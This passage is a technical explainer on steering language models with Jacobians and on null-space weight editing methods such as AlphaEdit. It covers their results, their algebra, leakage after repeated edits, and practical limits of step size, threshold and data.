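The most useful comparison is with a feedback controller that had the same targets but did not use Jacobians. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic and a truthfulness score that combines how often answers were true and how often they were informative.

| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: no Jacobians | Toxic: with Jacobians | Truthful: unsteered | Truthful: no Jacobians | Truthful: with Jacobians |
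|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 | – | – | – |

Using the Jacobians improved the average in every case, although the differences in truthfulness for Llama-3-8B and toxicity for Qwen-2.5-32B are within the reported variation. Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction in toxicity as about 30-fold to over 50-fold, but their results for all eight models range from 5-fold in Llama-3.1-70B to 110-fold in Llama-3.2-1B.

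Making the two larger Qwen models more truthful also lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 7 percentage points. Reducing toxicity barely changed MMLU scores in most models but often made the text less natural. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it raised the text's perplexity from 9 to 22. Perplexity is higher when another language model gives the text a lower probability. The controller without Jacobians raised it to 376, so planning with Jacobians limited the damage.

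### Changing weights where no activation goes

Editing a fact with a method such as ROME can also affect other answers, because the same weight matrix processes every input. *AlphaEdit* (2024) avoids this by restricting the weight change to directions that the activations to be preserved do not occupy.

Let W be the weight matrix, and let the columns of K be activations that enter it on text whose processing should stay the same. Changing W by Δ changes the outputs for this text by ΔK. To make that zero, AlphaEdit takes the eigenvectors u of KKᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. Each satisfies

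0 = uᵀKKᵀu = |Kᵀu|²

so u is perpendicular to every activation in K. If U is the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the directions that K does not use. Therefore PK = 0, and for any Δ

(W + ΔP)K = WK + ΔPK = WK

This result is exact and holds for changes of any size because the layer is linear in its input. If this layer's outputs stay the same on the preserved text, so does everything the later layers compute from them.

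The directions that AlphaEdit calls the null space are the null space of a data matrix, not of the Jacobian. In the toy layer y = h₁ + h₃, P keeps only h₃, which is always zero on the data, so an edit can change the coefficient on h₃ without changing existing outputs. The h₂ direction is in the null space of the Jacobian, but AlphaEdit could not use it because h₂ varies on the data, and giving it a nonzero weight would change existing outputs.

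An edit is also possible only if the new question's activation k has a component in the unused directions. To change the output for k by r, the edit must satisfy ΔPk = r, and the smallest solution has size |r|/|Pk|. If only a tenth of k's length lies in the unused directions, the edit has to be ten times as large as it would be without the restriction.

According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise the error on the new facts plus two penalties, one for disturbing facts from earlier edits and one for large changes. It doesn't penalise changes to the original knowledge, because the projection is supposed to make those changes zero.

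AlphaSteer, a steering method from 2025, applies the same projection to activations. It adds ΔPh to an activation h, where P projects onto the null space of activations from harmless prompts and Δ is trained to produce a refusal vector on harmful ones. Harmless prompts get almost no steering because Ph is close to zero for them. On harmful prompts, the added vector still has to lie along a direction that later layers respond to in order to change the output.

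### Leakage after repeated edits

*BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changes the knowledge it should preserve. In Llama 3 8B, on a standard set of facts for testing edits, this leakage was above zero and grew with the number of edits. It was often larger than with MEMIT, an older method that does not use a null space. *BetaEdit* attributes the leakage to AlphaEdit's null space being only approximate, and connects it to the severe damage to models after long series of edits.

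The cause is easy to see in the algebra. Activations from a large body of text usually have some variance in every direction, so the method has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. If uⱼ are the directions that P keeps and λⱼ their eigenvalues, the squared leakage is

‖ΔPK‖² = ∑ λⱼ |Δuⱼ|²

A small eigenvalue keeps the leakage small only if the weight change Δ is also small, and successive edits add to Δ. If their effects on the preserved outputs are unrelated, the squared leakage after 1,000 similar edits is about 1,000 times that of one edit, and it grows faster if the effects point in similar directions. This could also explain why AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT, since AlphaEdit drops the penalty that would otherwise limit changes to the original knowledge.

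The unused directions can also run out. If P keeps q directions, an edit can set arbitrary new outputs for at most q independent activations. Further edits will usually disturb earlier ones or fit the new facts only partly.

### Step size, threshold and data

Steering with a single Jacobian requires steps short enough for the linear approximation to hold. *Deep Causal Transcoding* tests this by comparing the actual change F(h + Rv) − F(h) with the prediction RJv for random directions v, increasing R until the squared error reaches a fixed value. Mack used this to find lengths at which curvature begins to matter, because the nonlinear search depends on curvature. Power Steering's approximation is most reliable below those lengths, although a vector that short may not change the text. In one Mistral model, even the length found this way was too short to have a meaningful effect, so Mack quadrupled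 it.

For longer moves, one can recompute the Jacobian after each small step. If F(h) = h² and we want to raise the output from 1 to 9, the slope at h = 1 is 2, so a single linear step adds 4 to h and gives 25. Many small steps with an updated slope lead to h = 3, which gives 9. *Activation Flow* (2026) does this for logits. At each point, it finds the shortest shift, shared by several prompts, that moves their logits in the desired direction, and sums these shifts into one steering vector.

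Recomputing the Jacobian helps only if the new estimates are accurate enough. Wang and colleagues found that updating an approximate Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation as keeping the first one. It also made steering less accurate, because the errors in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating.

Any threshold for "null" must account for the size of the change, since a large enough change along a near-null direction still has a large effect. In editing, a stricter threshold does not always reduce leakage. It lowers the eigenvalues in the leakage formula, but it also leaves fewer directions, so less of a new activation lies within them and the edit has to be larger.

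The data used to find the directions also have to resemble the inputs the model will later receive. Skifstad and colleagues tested their toxicity controller on comments from a different dataset, and the toxic share of Llama-3-8B's continuations still fell from 7.2% to 0.2%. This result is encouraging, although the task was the same for both datasets.

Null-space editing has a harder requirement because it must preserve everything else the model does. AlphaEdit computes its projection matrix P once, from a fixed sample, and does not protect activations outside the span of that sample. With a sample of 1,000 activations, at least 3,096 of 4,096 input directions will look unused. One could test for this by computing P from half of the sample and measuring the leakage on the other half.
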